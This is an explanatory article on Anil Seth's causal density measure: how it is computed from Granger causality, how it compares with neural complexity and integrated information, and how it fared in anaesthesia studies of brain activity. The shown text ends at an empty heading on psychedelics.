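# Causal density: Anil Seth's measure of complex dynamics and its proposed link to consciousness

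## What causal density measures and how it is calculated

Causal density measures how much the parts of a system help to predict one another's activity while still behaving differently from one another. The neuroscientist Anil Seth introduced it in 2005 to analyse simulated neural networks. A year later, Seth, Eugene Izhikevich, George Reeke and Gerald Edelman proposed it as one possible measure of how conscious a brain is.

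Doctors and researchers usually establish that people are conscious by asking them or by watching for a deliberate response. Neither method works with a patient who cannot speak or move. A measure computed from brain activity alone would avoid this problem. In *Causal density and integrated information as measures of conscious level*, Seth, Barrett and Barnett (2011) require such a measure to be high in vivid, alert wakefulness and low in dreamless sleep, coma and general anaesthesia. It would measure conscious level, which is how conscious a creature is overall, not what it is conscious of at a given moment.

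Causal density rests on a view about what changes in the brain as conscious level rises and falls, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi illustrated with two thought experiments about simple devices. A light-sensitive diode has two states, one for light and one for dark. A person who sees a bright, blank screen also registers "light", but that experience is one of a vast number the person could have had. A digital camera also has an enormous number of possible states, because its sensor holds millions of diodes. Unlike a conscious scene, however, the sensor can be split into independent parts. If someone cut it into single diodes, each would respond to light exactly as before.

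The camera has differentiation, meaning that its parts behave differently from one another, but it lacks integration, which requires the parts to influence one another so that the system behaves as a whole. On this view, which grew out of Edelman and Tononi's dynamic core hypothesis, a conscious brain has both at once. Their combination in a system's activity is called dynamical complexity. Causal density is one attempt to measure it, as are neural complexity and the various versions of phi.

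### From recordings to a number

The calculation starts with N simultaneous recordings, one for each element of the system, such as a simulated neuron or a scalp electrode. The rest of the calculation is based on Granger causality, a statistical notion that the economist Clive Granger formalised in 1969 from an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. X Granger-causes Y if adding X's past to the past of Y and any other included variables improves the prediction of Y.

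The first step is to fit an autoregressive model, a regression that predicts each element from past values of itself and the others. For element j it has the form

Xⱼ(t) = Σᵢ Σₖ aⱼᵢ(k) Xᵢ(t − k) + eⱼ(t)

where i runs over all N elements and k runs from 1 to p. The number p, the model order, is how many past time steps the regression uses. The a's are coefficients estimated from the data, and e is the error left over.

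Next comes a second regression for the same element Y, with X's past left out and everything else kept in. The error variance cannot shrink when a predictor goes missing. It stays the same if X's past was useless, and grows if X's past was helping. The logarithm of the ratio gives the strength of the link:

GC(X → Y) = ln [ error variance without X's past / error variance with X's past ]

A ratio of 1 gives a strength of zero. A significance test then gives the probability that a ratio as large as the observed one would occur by chance.

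The same comparison must be repeated for all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, because X may help predict Y even if Y does not help predict X. Both regressions also include the past of every other element. If A drives B and B drives C, recordings of A and C alone would suggest a direct link from A to C. Including B's past removes this spurious link because A's past then adds nothing to the prediction of C.

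Unweighted causal density is the share of the possible links that pass the test. With α significant links,

cd = α / (N(N − 1))

This always lies between 0 and 1. It shows how widely links spread through the system but ignores how strong they are. The weighted version takes strength into account. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, define it as the average over all ordered pairs:

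cdw = [1 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ GC(Xᵢ → Xⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Weighted causal density has no upper limit, and a few very strong links can dominate it. Its formula has changed since 2006, when it was a sum rather than an average, included only significant links, and used the logarithm of each link's F statistic (the quantity used to test significance) instead of the log variance ratio. The two formulas give quite different numbers for the same data.

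*Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis* (Seth, 2011), the manual for a free software toolbox, demonstrates the calculation on artificial data from five elements whose true connections are known. The program removes the average and any straight-line trend from each series, then looks for a suitable model order, the number of past steps used in the model. Two standard criteria give orders of 2 and 3, and the demonstration uses 3. Five elements make 20 ordered pairs, so the program divides its significance threshold of 0.01 by 20 to limit false positives across the tests. The five links that pass match the true connections and give an unweighted causal density of 5/20, or 0.25. The weighted value is 0.073.

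### A two-node example

In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) study a two-node network small enough to work out by hand. At each time step, each node's value is 0.4 times the sum of both nodes' previous values, plus random noise with variance 1. The noise in the two nodes may be independent or correlated.

The first case has independent noise and uses one past step. A regression that includes both nodes' previous values can predict everything except the new noise, so its error variance is 1. Leaving out the second node increases the error. Each node has a variance of 17/9, about 1.89, and the correlation between them is 8/17, about 0.47. The first node's previous value therefore leaves 78% of the variance in the second node's previous value unexplained, or about 1.47. The second node affects the first through a coefficient of 0.4, so this unexplained part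 adds 0.4² × 1.47 = 0.235 to the error variance. The ratio of the two error variances is 1.235, and its logarithm is 0.211. The network is symmetric, so the value in the other direction and the average are also 0.211.

For any noise correlation c, the same steps give a weighted causal density of ln[1 + 4(1 − c²)/(17 + 8c)].

| Noise correlation | Correlation between the nodes | Error variance without the other node | Weighted causal density |
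|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 1.235 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.143 | 0.134 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.031 | 0.031 |

If the coupling of 0.4 drops to zero, so that each node is pure noise, weighted causal density is zero whatever the noise correlation.

The unweighted version, by contrast, equals 1 in all three rows, given enough data. A significance test only checks whether there is any improvement, and with a long enough recording it will detect one of any size. The required length differs between rows. At a threshold of 0.01, an 80% chance of detecting a given link requires roughly 50 time steps with independent noise and roughly 370 at a noise correlation of 0.9. In practice, the unweighted measure therefore depends partly on how much data the experimenter collected, and comparisons between recordings of different lengths can mislead.

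The 2006 weighted formula has the same weakness, because F statistics grow with the length of the recording. For the network with independent noise, it gives about 10.9 from 1,000 time steps and about 15.5 from 10,000. The later formula gives 0.211 for both lengths.

### Why the measure vanishes at both extremes

Causal density is zero when elements are independent, because the past of one does not help predict the future of another. It is also zero when elements are nearly identical, because each one's past already contains nearly everything in the other's, which therefore adds nothing to the prediction. Causal density is high only when elements differ enough to carry information of their own and interact enough for that information to help predict each other's futures. In this sense, it measures dynamical complexity.

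The second of these zeros has a cost. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compare Granger causality with a more direct quantity: how strongly the receiving element responds, relative to its noise, when the source fluctuates by a typical amount. For two elements and one past step they prove that

proportional growth in error variance = response × (1 − ρ²)

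where ρ is the correlation between the elements. In the two-node network the response actually rises with noise correlation, from 0.30 to 0.37 to 0.43, because the nodes fluctuate more. The factor 1 − ρ² falls much faster, from 0.78 to 0.38 to 0.07, and takes causal density down with it.

A low score is therefore ambiguous. Two nodes with a coupling of 0.4 and highly correlated noise score 0.031, but so do two nodes with independent noise and a coupling of only about 0.17. A defender of the measure can reply that the nodes with correlated noise should score low because they are near-copies of each other and lack differentiation. That seems right if the aim is to measure dynamical complexity, but a fall in causal density is then not evidence that connections have weakened.

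Cattafesta and colleagues also prove that adding more elements to the regressions can only widen the gap. They measured the gap in brain scans of ten people at rest, with 80 regions grouped into eight networks. On average, Granger causality between networks was 39% below the response when conditioned on the receiving network alone, and 73% below when conditioned on all the other regions too. Causal density by definition conditions on all the other recorded elements, so recording more channels from the same brain will tend to give weaker links, and values are comparable only between recordings that use the same set of elements.

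### Variants and transfer entropy

The basic measure covers only influences between single elements, but influences in a brain may also run between groups. Barrett and colleagues extend it to groups by replacing the error variance with the determinant of the error covariance matrix, which reflects both the size of a group's errors and how independent they are of one another. Averaging over every division of the system into a source group and a target group gives bipartition causal density, and averaging over every choice of source, target and remainder gives tripartition causal density. These versions require more computation, since eight elements have 56 ordered pairs but 254 ordered bipartitions and 6,050 tripartitions.

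A partial version is meant to reduce the effect of unrecorded influences. It adds the present values of the conditioning elements to both regressions, since an unrecorded influence should also show up there. This works only if the influence affects all the recorded elements about equally. A spectral version splits each link's strength by frequency, which is useful for brain signals because different frequency bands have different interpretations. However, it has no standard significance test, so researchers have to estimate thresholds by reshuffling the data many times.

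All of these use linear regression, and brains are not linear. The natural nonlinear counterpart is transfer entropy, the information X's past gives about Y's future beyond Y's own past. Its terms are uncertainty and information where Granger causality has prediction and error, and it does not assume any particular form of relationship. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that for Gaussian variables the two differ only by a constant:

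Granger causality = 2 × transfer entropy

The proof starts from the fact that the entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on the logarithm of its variance. The uncertainty left in Y given the relevant pasts depends in the same way on the error variance of the regression. Transfer entropy is the difference between this uncertainty without X's past and with it, so it equals half the log ratio of the two error variances. Mediano and colleagues define causal density as an average of transfer entropies, so on their definition the three values in the table become 0.106, 0.067 and 0.015.

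Nonlinear methods add nothing when the data are Gaussian, because a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process is necessarily linear. For other data, a nonzero Granger causality still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can also detect nonlinear dependence that a linear regression misses. Transfer entropy is much harder to estimate than Granger causality, and crude methods that sort the data into bins often fail to converge on the right value.

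### What the data must be like

The regressions assume that the signals are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties do not change over the period analysed. The two-node network is stationary only if the coupling stays below 0.5; at or above that, its variance grows without limit. Formal tests for stationarity in real recordings can disagree, and in Seth's demonstration one test flagged a variable that another passed. A common remedy is to analyse the change from each time step to the next instead of the raw values, though the result then describes links between changes. Another is to cut the recording into short windows, each of which is more likely to be stationary. Filtering the signal to a frequency band of interest is risky. When Seth restricted the artificial data to 50–80 Hz, a band that included the frequency at which the elements interacted, the inferred links were badly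 wrong.

Causal density also depends on the choice of p. If p is too small, the model misses influences that take longer to act. The restricted regression may also predict less well than it should, which inflates causal density. In the two-node network with independent noise, letting each node's prediction use its whole past lowers the value from 0.211 to 0.170. If p is too large, the model fits noise, and because estimated links are never negative, this raises the average. With 500 time steps and a p of 10, the estimate for a link that does not exist averages about 0.02, not far below the true value of 0.031 in the last row of the table. Standard criteria for choosing p balance accuracy against the number of coefficients, and Seth advises checking that results hold across several values of p.

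The full model for N elements at order p has pN² coefficients to estimate. Five elements at order 3 need 75. For 64 electrodes at order 10 the number is 40,960, but two seconds of recording at 250 samples per second contain only 32,000 measurements across all electrodes. A longer window provides more data for estimation, but the signals are less likely to be stationary over it. For large sets of electrodes, there may be no window length that satisfies both requirements, and researchers then have to use fewer elements or approximations.

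Even with ideal data, Granger causality measures statistical prediction and does not prove a physical mechanism. Barnett and colleagues state that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causes unambiguously. If an unrecorded region drives two recorded ones, and its signal reaches one sooner than the other, the activity of the region reached first will help predict the activity of the second. Causal density will then rise even though no connection runs between the two recorded regions.

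## Comparison with neural complexity and integrated information

Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman introduced neural complexity in 1994, and in 2004 Tononi built a theory of consciousness around phi, a measure of integrated information. Like causal density, which came later, both measures are meant to be high when a system combines differentiation with integration. The three are calculated so differently that the same system can score high on one and zero on another.

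### Neural complexity and the original phi

Neural complexity uses mutual information, which is how much the state of one part reduces uncertainty about the state of another. The calculation takes every subset of k elements, finds the mutual information between that subset and all the remaining elements, and averages over the subsets of that size. It then adds up the averages for every size from one element to half the system:

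C = Σₖ ⟨ MI(subset of size k; the rest) ⟩, for k from 1 to N/2

The value is high if each subset can take many different states and those states make a difference to the rest of the system.

Calculating the original version of phi requires intervening in the system. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, divides the system into two parts, A and B, and replaces A's outputs with random noise in which every possible pattern is equally likely. Because B has no influence on the noise, the mutual information between the noise and B's response measures A's effect on B. Repeating the procedure in the other direction gives B's effect on A, and the sum of the two is the effective information across that division. Phi is the effective information across the weakest division, called the minimum information partition. Phi is zero for the camera sensor described earlier,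 because noise in some diodes does not affect the others.

Small parts cannot carry much information, so a plain search for the lowest value would nearly always split off a single element. To prevent this, Tononi divides each value by the maximum entropy of the smaller part during the search, but reports the undivided value as phi. The search must also cover every subset of the system. A subset with phi above zero that is not part of a larger subset with higher phi is a "complex". According to Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), each complex is a subject of experience, and its phi is the amount of consciousness it has.

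| | Neural complexity | Phi (2004) | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of influence | Ignored | Both directions, added together | One value per direction |
| Time | Same moment | Effect after a chosen interval | Past to future |
| Activity | What the system does | What it could do, given noise | What the system does |
| Interactions included | All divisions in two | Weakest division only | All ordered pairs |
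| Work for 20 elements | 524,287 divisions | 1.7 billion divisions, counting every subset | 380 links |

The two-node network from the previous section illustrates the first two rows. As the noise correlation rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9, neural complexity rises from 0.13 to 0.48 to 1.31, while causal density falls. Shared input alone can produce neural complexity, which is still 0.83 when the noise correlation is 0.9 and the coupling is zero, so that neither node affects the other. In larger systems with a limited number of states, however, nodes with nearly identical activity score low on neural complexity because they have so few distinct states between them.

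Phi is harder to measure than the table suggests, because each division of the system needs its own experiment with noise. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, consider this infeasible for anything but trivial or simulated systems. They also point out that the three measures are closely related. Bipartition causal density is in effect a time-directed neural complexity, and phi is loosely the strength of the weakest two-way causal link between halves of a system.

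### Phi and the choice of variables

When Seth and his co-authors proposed causal density as a measure of consciousness in 2006, they also published a theorem about the 2004 phi. It concerns a simple network of n neurons in the style of John Hopfield's models, in which every neuron connects to every neuron, itself included. A neuron outputs +1 if its state is zero or above, and −1 otherwise. Its next state is a weighted sum of all the outputs:

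xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ 2ʲ f(xⱼ(t))

where f(xⱼ) is the output of neuron j. The right-hand side is the same for every i, so all the neurons have identical states after one step. The last neuron also has a weight of 2ⁿ, which is more than all the other weights combined, so its sign decides the sign of the sum. Within two steps the network settles into one of two fixed states and stays there. With three neurons the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and every neuron ends up at either +14 or −14.

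The phi of this nearly inert network is nevertheless n bits. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any part A with k neurons and replace their outputs with random values of +1 and −1. This gives 2ᵏ equally likely patterns.
2. Each pattern produces a different sum, for the same reason that each string of binary digits stands for a different number. Weights of 2 and 4, for example, give −6, −2, 2 or 6.
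3. The neurons in the other part, B, take on this sum, so their state identifies A's pattern exactly. The effect of A on B is therefore k bits.
4. By the same argument, the effect of B on A is n − k bits, and the total is n.
5. The total is n for every division, so it is also n for the weakest one. A smaller subset of m neurons has only m bits, which makes the whole network the complex.

The paper then describes the same network by each neuron's output instead of its internal sum. The network behaves identically, but every neuron in B now has the same value, either +1 or −1, so B can carry at most 1 bit about A. A can likewise carry at most 1 bit about B, so phi cannot exceed 2 bits, however many neurons the network has.

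Tononi's rule for such cases is to use the description that gives the highest phi. Seth and his co-authors reply that nobody can apply the rule in practice if phi has no upper limit. A defender could still say that, with n fixed, the rule selects the internal sums for this network, but then a network that only rests in one of two states can have any amount of consciousness, given enough neurons. The problem is worse with continuous variables. Two oscillators locked in step have infinite phi, because the phase of one specifies the phase of the other to unlimited precision.

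Causal density and neural complexity also depend on the choice of variables, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose someone records the sum and difference of the two nodes in the two-node network instead of each node separately. The next value of the sum depends only on its own previous value, and the difference is pure noise. Neither helps to predict the other, so with independent noise, weighted causal density drops from 0.211 to zero. Changing the units of a signal has no effect, but mixing signals does, and EEG researchers mix signals whenever they choose a reference electrode.

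The authors think this is a bigger problem for phi than for causal density, because only phi is meant to be a fundamental quantity corresponding to the amount of experience. That is a fair defence of causal density as a practical index, because researchers can use one fixed set of electrodes to compare the same person awake and asleep. The defence is weaker when comparing different kinds of system, for which there may be no agreed set of elements.

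### Later versions of phi and the one-way chain

The theorem applies to the 2004 definition, which later versions replaced. In 2008 David Balduzzi and Tononi redefined phi as the information a system's current state gives about its previous state, beyond what the parts give separately, assuming that all previous states were equally likely. This definition works only for systems that have discrete states and whose future depends only on the present. Barrett and Seth's empirical phi uses the distribution of states the system actually visits, so it can be estimated from recordings. Like causal density, it measures activity rather than capacity.

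Computing empirical phi still requires finding the weakest division, which can make the estimate unstable. In one of Barrett and Seth's eight-element networks, two divisions were almost tied in the search but had different phi values, 0.127 and 0.097. Of ten simulations of 3,000 time steps each, six gave estimates near the first value and four near the second. Causal density avoids this problem because computing it does not involve choosing a division.

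IIT 3.0 (2014) and IIT 4.0 (2023) again based phi on what a system could do. They measure how far its mechanisms constrain both its past and its future, and they test each division of the system by cutting connections in one direction at a time. As a result, phi is zero for any purely feedforward system, one in which influence never loops back. Such a system can always be divided so that one part sends nothing to the other, which leaves no connections to cut in that direction.

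In a chain of ten noisy elements where each influences only the next, nine of the 90 possible links are present, so with enough data unweighted causal density is 0.1. The weighted value is only about 0.006 if each connection has a strength of 0.25. Phi is zero in IIT 3.0 and 4.0. Connecting the last element back to the first raises unweighted causal density only from 9/90 to 10/90, but phi can rise above zero. For a chain of N elements, unweighted causal density is 1/N, so it falls as the chain gets longer but never reaches zero.

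Older versions of phi do not treat feedforward systems this way. Tononi gives 10 bits for a one-way chain of four elements, and Barrett and Seth report an empirical phi of 0.032 for a chain of eight, compared with 0.065 for a one-way ring and 0.128 for a two-way ring. Whether phi and causal density disagree about feedforward systems depends on the version of phi. With IIT 3.0 and 4.0 they disagree in principle, because causal density requires only that elements predict one another, not that influence returns to its source.

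### Comparison on simulated networks

Mediano and colleagues, whose 2018 study supplied the two-node network, compared causal density with five measures of integrated information that use a system's own activity:

- Whole-minus-sum phi is Barrett and Seth's empirical phi: the information that the whole carries from past to future, minus what the parts carry separately.
- Integrated stochastic interaction is the extra uncertainty about the past that results from splitting the system.
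- Integrated synergy is the information about the future that the parts provide only jointly.
- Decoder-based phi is the information lost by a decoder that ignores dependence between the parts.
- Geometric phi is the distance from the system to the most similar model without connections between the parts.

All the networks were linear with Gaussian noise. No two measures agreed across all the tests, and they differed even on a network of two nodes. As the noise correlation between the nodes approached 1, causal density, integrated synergy and decoder-based phi fell to zero, as they should when the nodes become copies of each other. Geometric phi did not change, and integrated stochastic interaction grew without limit. Whole-minus-sum phi fell from 0.086 with independent noise to −0.203 at a correlation of 0.5 and −0.447 at 0.9.

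The same three measures, causal density, integrated synergy and decoder-based phi, did best on random eight-node networks. With overall coupling strength held fixed, they peaked at an intermediate number of connections and an intermediate average correlation between nodes. Mediano and colleagues conclude that all three reflect both differentiation and integration. But more noise correlation lowered causal density and integrated synergy while raising decoder-based phi. Causal density also has a practical advantage, because it is the only one of the three with known ways to estimate it from continuous data of any distribution.

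None of the measures tracked how complex a network's wiring was. Mediano and colleagues ranked six eight-node networks by small-world index, which is high when a network has tight local clusters but short paths between distant nodes. A one-way ring came last on this index but second on causal density, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.14. A high score is therefore poor evidence of elaborate wiring, though this is not necessarily a fault in a measure of activity.

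These results do not apply directly to causal density as usually defined. To treat all six measures alike, Mediano and colleagues calculated each one between two equal halves of the network and took the lowest value over all such divisions. For eight nodes, their "causal density" is therefore the average of two transfer entropies across whichever of the 35 divisions gives the lowest value. The standard measure averages 56 links between single elements, each conditioned on the other six. The two calculations are the same only for the two-node network.

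In the simplest of the eight-node networks, weighted causal density, calculated between single elements with one past step, is 0.237 for the one-way ring, 0.084 for a two-way ring and 0.019 for a fully connected network. Mediano and colleagues found the same order. The unweighted version reverses it, with values of 0.14, 0.29 and 1, because it counts each of the 56 weak links in the fully connected network as much as each of the eight strong links in the one-way ring. The favourable results thus seem to carry over to the weighted measure in these cases, but they do not support the unweighted one.

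### What kinds of information causal density combines

Some of the disagreement can be explained precisely by separating different kinds of information. Information that two elements carry about a third variable is redundant if each element provides it alone, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to both the past and the future of a two-element system. Information can start out as redundant, unique to element 1, unique to element 2 or synergistic, and end up as any of these four, which makes 16 kinds, or "atoms".

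Transfer entropy from element 1 to element 2 is the sum of four atoms:

TE(1 → 2) = (Syn → Red) + (Syn → Un₂) + (Un₁ → Red) + (Un₁ → Un₂)

Only the last is transfer in the ordinary sense, where information that only element 1 carried is later carried only by element 2. In Un₁ → Red, both elements end up with information that only element 1 had. The two remaining atoms start as synergy, which neither element had alone. Swapping the labels gives the transfer entropy in the other direction, which also includes Syn → Red. Causal density adds the two directions, so it counts this atom twice.

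*Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, gives an extreme case. Two elements start as independent coin tosses, and both then become 1 if the tosses differed and 0 if they matched. Only 1 bit passes from past to future, but the two transfer entropies add up to 2 bits. Causal density normally averages them, which gives 1 bit but does not remove the bias towards this kind of information. The table below compares this system with three others that also carry exactly 1 bit over one step from random starting values.

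| What happens next | Atom | Whole-minus-sum phi | Causal density (average transfer entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element 2 copies element 1; element 1 is random | Un₁ → Un₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Element 1 shows whether the two differed; element 2 is random | Syn → Un₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both elements show whether the two differed | Syn → Red | 1 | 1 |
| Both are random, but they differ if and only if they differed before | Syn → Syn | 1 | 0 |

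In the last row, nothing predicts either element's future, so causal density is zero, even though the pair as a whole preserves 1 bit perfectly. Causal density misses every atom that ends as synergy because it is based on predicting elements one at a time.

The decomposition also explains why phi can be negative. Whole-minus-sum phi subtracts the information in each part, so it subtracts twice any information that both parts share. Adding this shared information back once gives the revised phi, which for the two-node network is 0.298, 0.154 and 0.032 at the three noise correlations. In a study of four mammalian species, *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) set out how revised phi overlaps with causal density. Both include the two pure transfer atoms and the three in which synergy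 ends up in single elements or in both. Causal density also includes the two duplication atoms and counts Syn → Red twice, whereas revised phi also includes the four atoms that end as synergy.

Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing in static and dynamical Gaussian systems*, notes that with more than two elements, causal density counts synergistic information several times and neglects redundant information. If Y and Z carry the same information about X's future, neither improves the prediction of X once the regression includes the other, so both links are measured as zero. This is a side effect of the conditioning that removes spurious links.

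These problems limit what "integration" can mean when applied to causal density. A high value could reflect information that moved, was duplicated or arose from a combination of elements, and information that exists only in the whole can be present even when the value is low. The same ambiguity appears in real data. In recordings from 40 healthy people watching Disney's *Fantasia*, Mediano and colleagues found more transfer entropy from breathing to heart rate than in the reverse direction. The difference came from synergy that ended up in the heart signal alone, while pure transfer did not differ significantly between directions.

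The decomposition's own weakness is that it depends on a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. Calculating the 16 atoms takes 16 equations. Standard information theory supplies only nine, and the rest require such a definition. Mediano and colleagues mainly define redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any single element provides, and they obtained similar results with a second definition. Under their main definition, all the transfer entropy in the two-node network is Syn → Red. The two directions add up to 0.211 with independent noise, but half of that is the same information counted again. A definition that assigned the nodes some unique information would give a different breakdown, although the four-atom formula for transfer entropy would still hold.

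## The proposed link to consciousness and the tests on brain recordings

The case for causal density as a measure of conscious level builds on Tononi's comparison of conscious experience with a diode and a camera. Someone who looks at a red triangle sees one thing, not a colour and a separate shape. The argument runs:

1. Every conscious experience is unified and differs from a vast number of other possible experiences.
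2. The neural process behind experience must therefore be integrated and differentiated.
3. Causal density is high only when activity is both integrated and differentiated.
4. Causal density should therefore be high in conscious brains and low in unconscious ones.

### From experience to neural activity

Few researchers dispute step 1 for ordinary waking experience, though it rests on introspection. The qualifications from the previous section apply to step 3. Causal density can be zero when information exists only in the system as a whole, and it can be above zero in a one-way chain.

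Step 2 is the most contentious, because a process need not share the properties of the experience it produces. The neurons that respond to green are not green, and the neurons behind a unified experience need not form a unified process.

There is a reasonable argument for linking consciousness to differentiation. If every difference in experience requires a difference in the brain, a brain capable of a million experiences needs at least a million states. But this argument is about the range of states a brain can enter, whereas causal density depends on how much the parts differ from one another during a recording. A brain whose regions all did the same thing at each moment could still pass through many states, but its causal density would be close to zero.

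No such counting argument exists for integration. The unity of experience might require regions to influence one another, but perhaps they only need to send signals to a common target. Observation provides better support. Barrett, Murphy and colleagues (2012) note in *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia* that people seem to lose consciousness both when brain activity breaks up into separate parts and when it becomes excessively integrated, as in generalised epileptic seizures.

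Edelman and Tononi's dynamic core hypothesis is a biological version of step 2. They proposed that only some of the brain's neurons contribute to experience at any moment. These neurons form a cluster, the core, whose members interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain for hundreds of milliseconds. Two-way connections within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus deep in the brain, hold the cluster together. Its membership keeps changing, and its activity must be highly differentiated. Causal density covers only part of this idea, because it measures whichever elements the experimenter recorded and does not locate the core. A whole-brain average could stay the same while the core dissolved and other regions became more active.

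Seth later used the term "explanatory correlates" for neural properties that both accompany consciousness and account for some feature of experience, such as its unity. Large, slow delta waves in the electroencephalogram (EEG), by contrast, often accompany unconsciousness but do not explain unity. They are also an unreliable sign of unconsciousness. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, list several situations in which conscious people have them, including after taking the epilepsy drug tiagabine. Causal density can be an explanatory correlate only if step 2 is right, but it could be a useful index either way, provided that it rises and falls with conscious level.

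### Necessary or sufficient

Seth and Edelman regard high complexity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Tononi makes the much stronger claim that consciousness *is* integrated information, so an unconscious system with a great deal of integrated information would refute it. A highly complex unconscious system would not refute Seth and Edelman's view, because they could say that it lacked something else consciousness requires. Refuting their view would take a conscious system with low complexity, and causal density has no agreed threshold for "low".

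A measure of conscious level must fall when people lose consciousness and rise again when they regain it. Most tests of this so far involve anaesthesia, and many examine single connections or pairs of signals instead of causal density.

### Granger causality under propofol

Barrett and colleagues compared seven people at rest with the same people after the anaesthetic propofol had made them unresponsive to commands. They used EEG recordings to estimate activity in two regions on the brain's midline, the anterior and posterior cingulate cortices, and averaged the nine signals from each region into one. They cut the recordings into two-second segments, short enough to be roughly stationary, and based each prediction on the previous 20 time steps, or 80 milliseconds. Estimates of Granger causality are biased upward, so they also calculated it for 1,000 random pairs of segments from different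 times, which could not really help predict each other, and subtracted the average from their estimates.

Granger causality rose when people lost consciousness. Over the range 0.5–40 Hz, six of the seven people had a significant increase in at least one direction, and nobody had a significant decrease. The researchers describe the increase as bidirectional in most subjects, but over this range only two people had significant increases in both directions. The clearest change was from front to back in the gamma band (25–40 Hz), where six people had increases. From back to front in the same band, two had increases and one had a decrease.

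The prediction could still be correct despite this apparent contradiction, because two regions cannot give the causal density of a brain. Two regions have only two directed links, one each way, whereas ten regions have 90. If two of those 90 links rose in strength from 0.05 to 0.10 while the other 88 fell from 0.05 to 0.04, the average would fall from 0.050 to 0.041.

An analysis of only two signals also cannot control for the influence of other regions. Suppose a third region sends the same random signal to both, the signal reaches one of them a step earlier, and each adds its own noise with the same variance as the signal. The region that receives the signal first will then Granger-cause the other with a strength of ln(2/1.5), or 0.288, even though the two are not connected. Including enough of the third region's past in the analysis reduces this to zero. Barrett and colleagues suggest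 that the increase could be part of a wider breakdown that would appear only with more regions.

*Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information* (Pullon, Yan and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a whole-brain measure. The study reanalysed recordings from 31 scalp electrodes on 16 volunteers, who received slowly increasing doses of propofol over 48 minutes. About once a minute, the volunteers pressed a button to show whether two words were the same. The researchers calculated Granger causality for all 930 ordered pairs of electrodes and scaled the results to each person's values at the start of the infusion.

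The largest change was at the slowest frequencies, 0.5–1 Hz:

| Time | Median Granger causality (scaled) |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes before loss of response | 0.15 |
| At loss of response | 0.11 |
| 2 minutes after | 0.06 |
| 15 minutes after | 0.01 |
| At return of response | 0.48 |

In 14 of the 16 people the changes were abrupt, although the drug concentration changed gradually. Closing the eyes also lowered Granger causality, but not by enough to explain the whole fall.

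The fall is in the predicted direction, but the measure is an average of pairwise links, not causal density, which conditions each link on all the other elements. Pullon and colleagues deliberately avoided conditioning. They argue that propofol acts on the whole brain, so removing influences common to many electrodes could hide its main effect. In the three-region example above, silencing the third region would lower the pairwise value from 0.288 to zero, while the conditioned value would be zero throughout. The fall they found could therefore come largely from a change in shared input, and causal density might have missed it.

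Pullon and colleagues attribute the difference from Barrett and colleagues' earlier study partly to conditioning, but that study also analysed just two signals at a time. Differences in regions, frequencies and signal processing are more plausible explanations. Barrett and colleagues found an increase mainly above 12 Hz, and Pullon and colleagues found their smallest decreases at 21–30 Hz. For dreamless sleep, Pullon and colleagues cite a Granger causality study of slow-wave sleep that also found no fall.

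### Causal density in four species

Luppi and colleagues tested causal density itself, alongside revised phi and other measures. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen.

| Species | Sample | Anaesthetics | Revised phi | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 | Sevoflurane | Fell, then rose on waking | Fell, but did not rise on waking |
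| Macaque | 5 | Sevoflurane, propofol, ketamine | Fell | No significant change |
| Marmoset | 4 | Sevoflurane, propofol, isoflurane | Fell | No significant change |
| Mouse | 43 | Halothane, medetomidine–isoflurane | Fell under halothane only | Only significant change was a rise |

Only the human result is in the predicted direction, and even in humans causal density did not recover when people woke up. In another experiment, the researchers electrically stimulated the central thalamus of two macaques during continuous propofol anaesthesia. The animals became responsive again and their revised phi rose, but causal density did not change significantly.

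Causal density and three other measures together explained 57% of the variation in the macaques' arousal scores, which ran from 0 (unresponsive) to 11 (fully alert). Revised phi accounted for 51% of that explained variation. Net information flow, which is high when more information passes one way than the other, came second, so causal density ranked third at best.

The mice were under lighter anaesthesia than the humans and macaques, which might explain why their causal density did not fall, but not why it rose. The main analyses also compared only two regions at a time, without conditioning on the rest of the brain, so a fully conditioned version might behave differently. The rise in mice does not contradict Seth and Edelman's claim, since they do not say that complexity is sufficient for consciousness. The human recovery data fit the claim less well, because those people were awake again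 without a clear increase in causal density. With only 15 people, however, a modest increase could have gone undetected.

Both this study and Pullon and colleagues' used responsiveness as their sign of consciousness, but unresponsive people can still be conscious. Sarasso and colleagues point out that people who were unresponsive under ketamine can report experiences afterwards. A measure that falls under every anaesthetic, as revised phi did in macaques, may partly reflect the ability to respond.

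### Psychedelics

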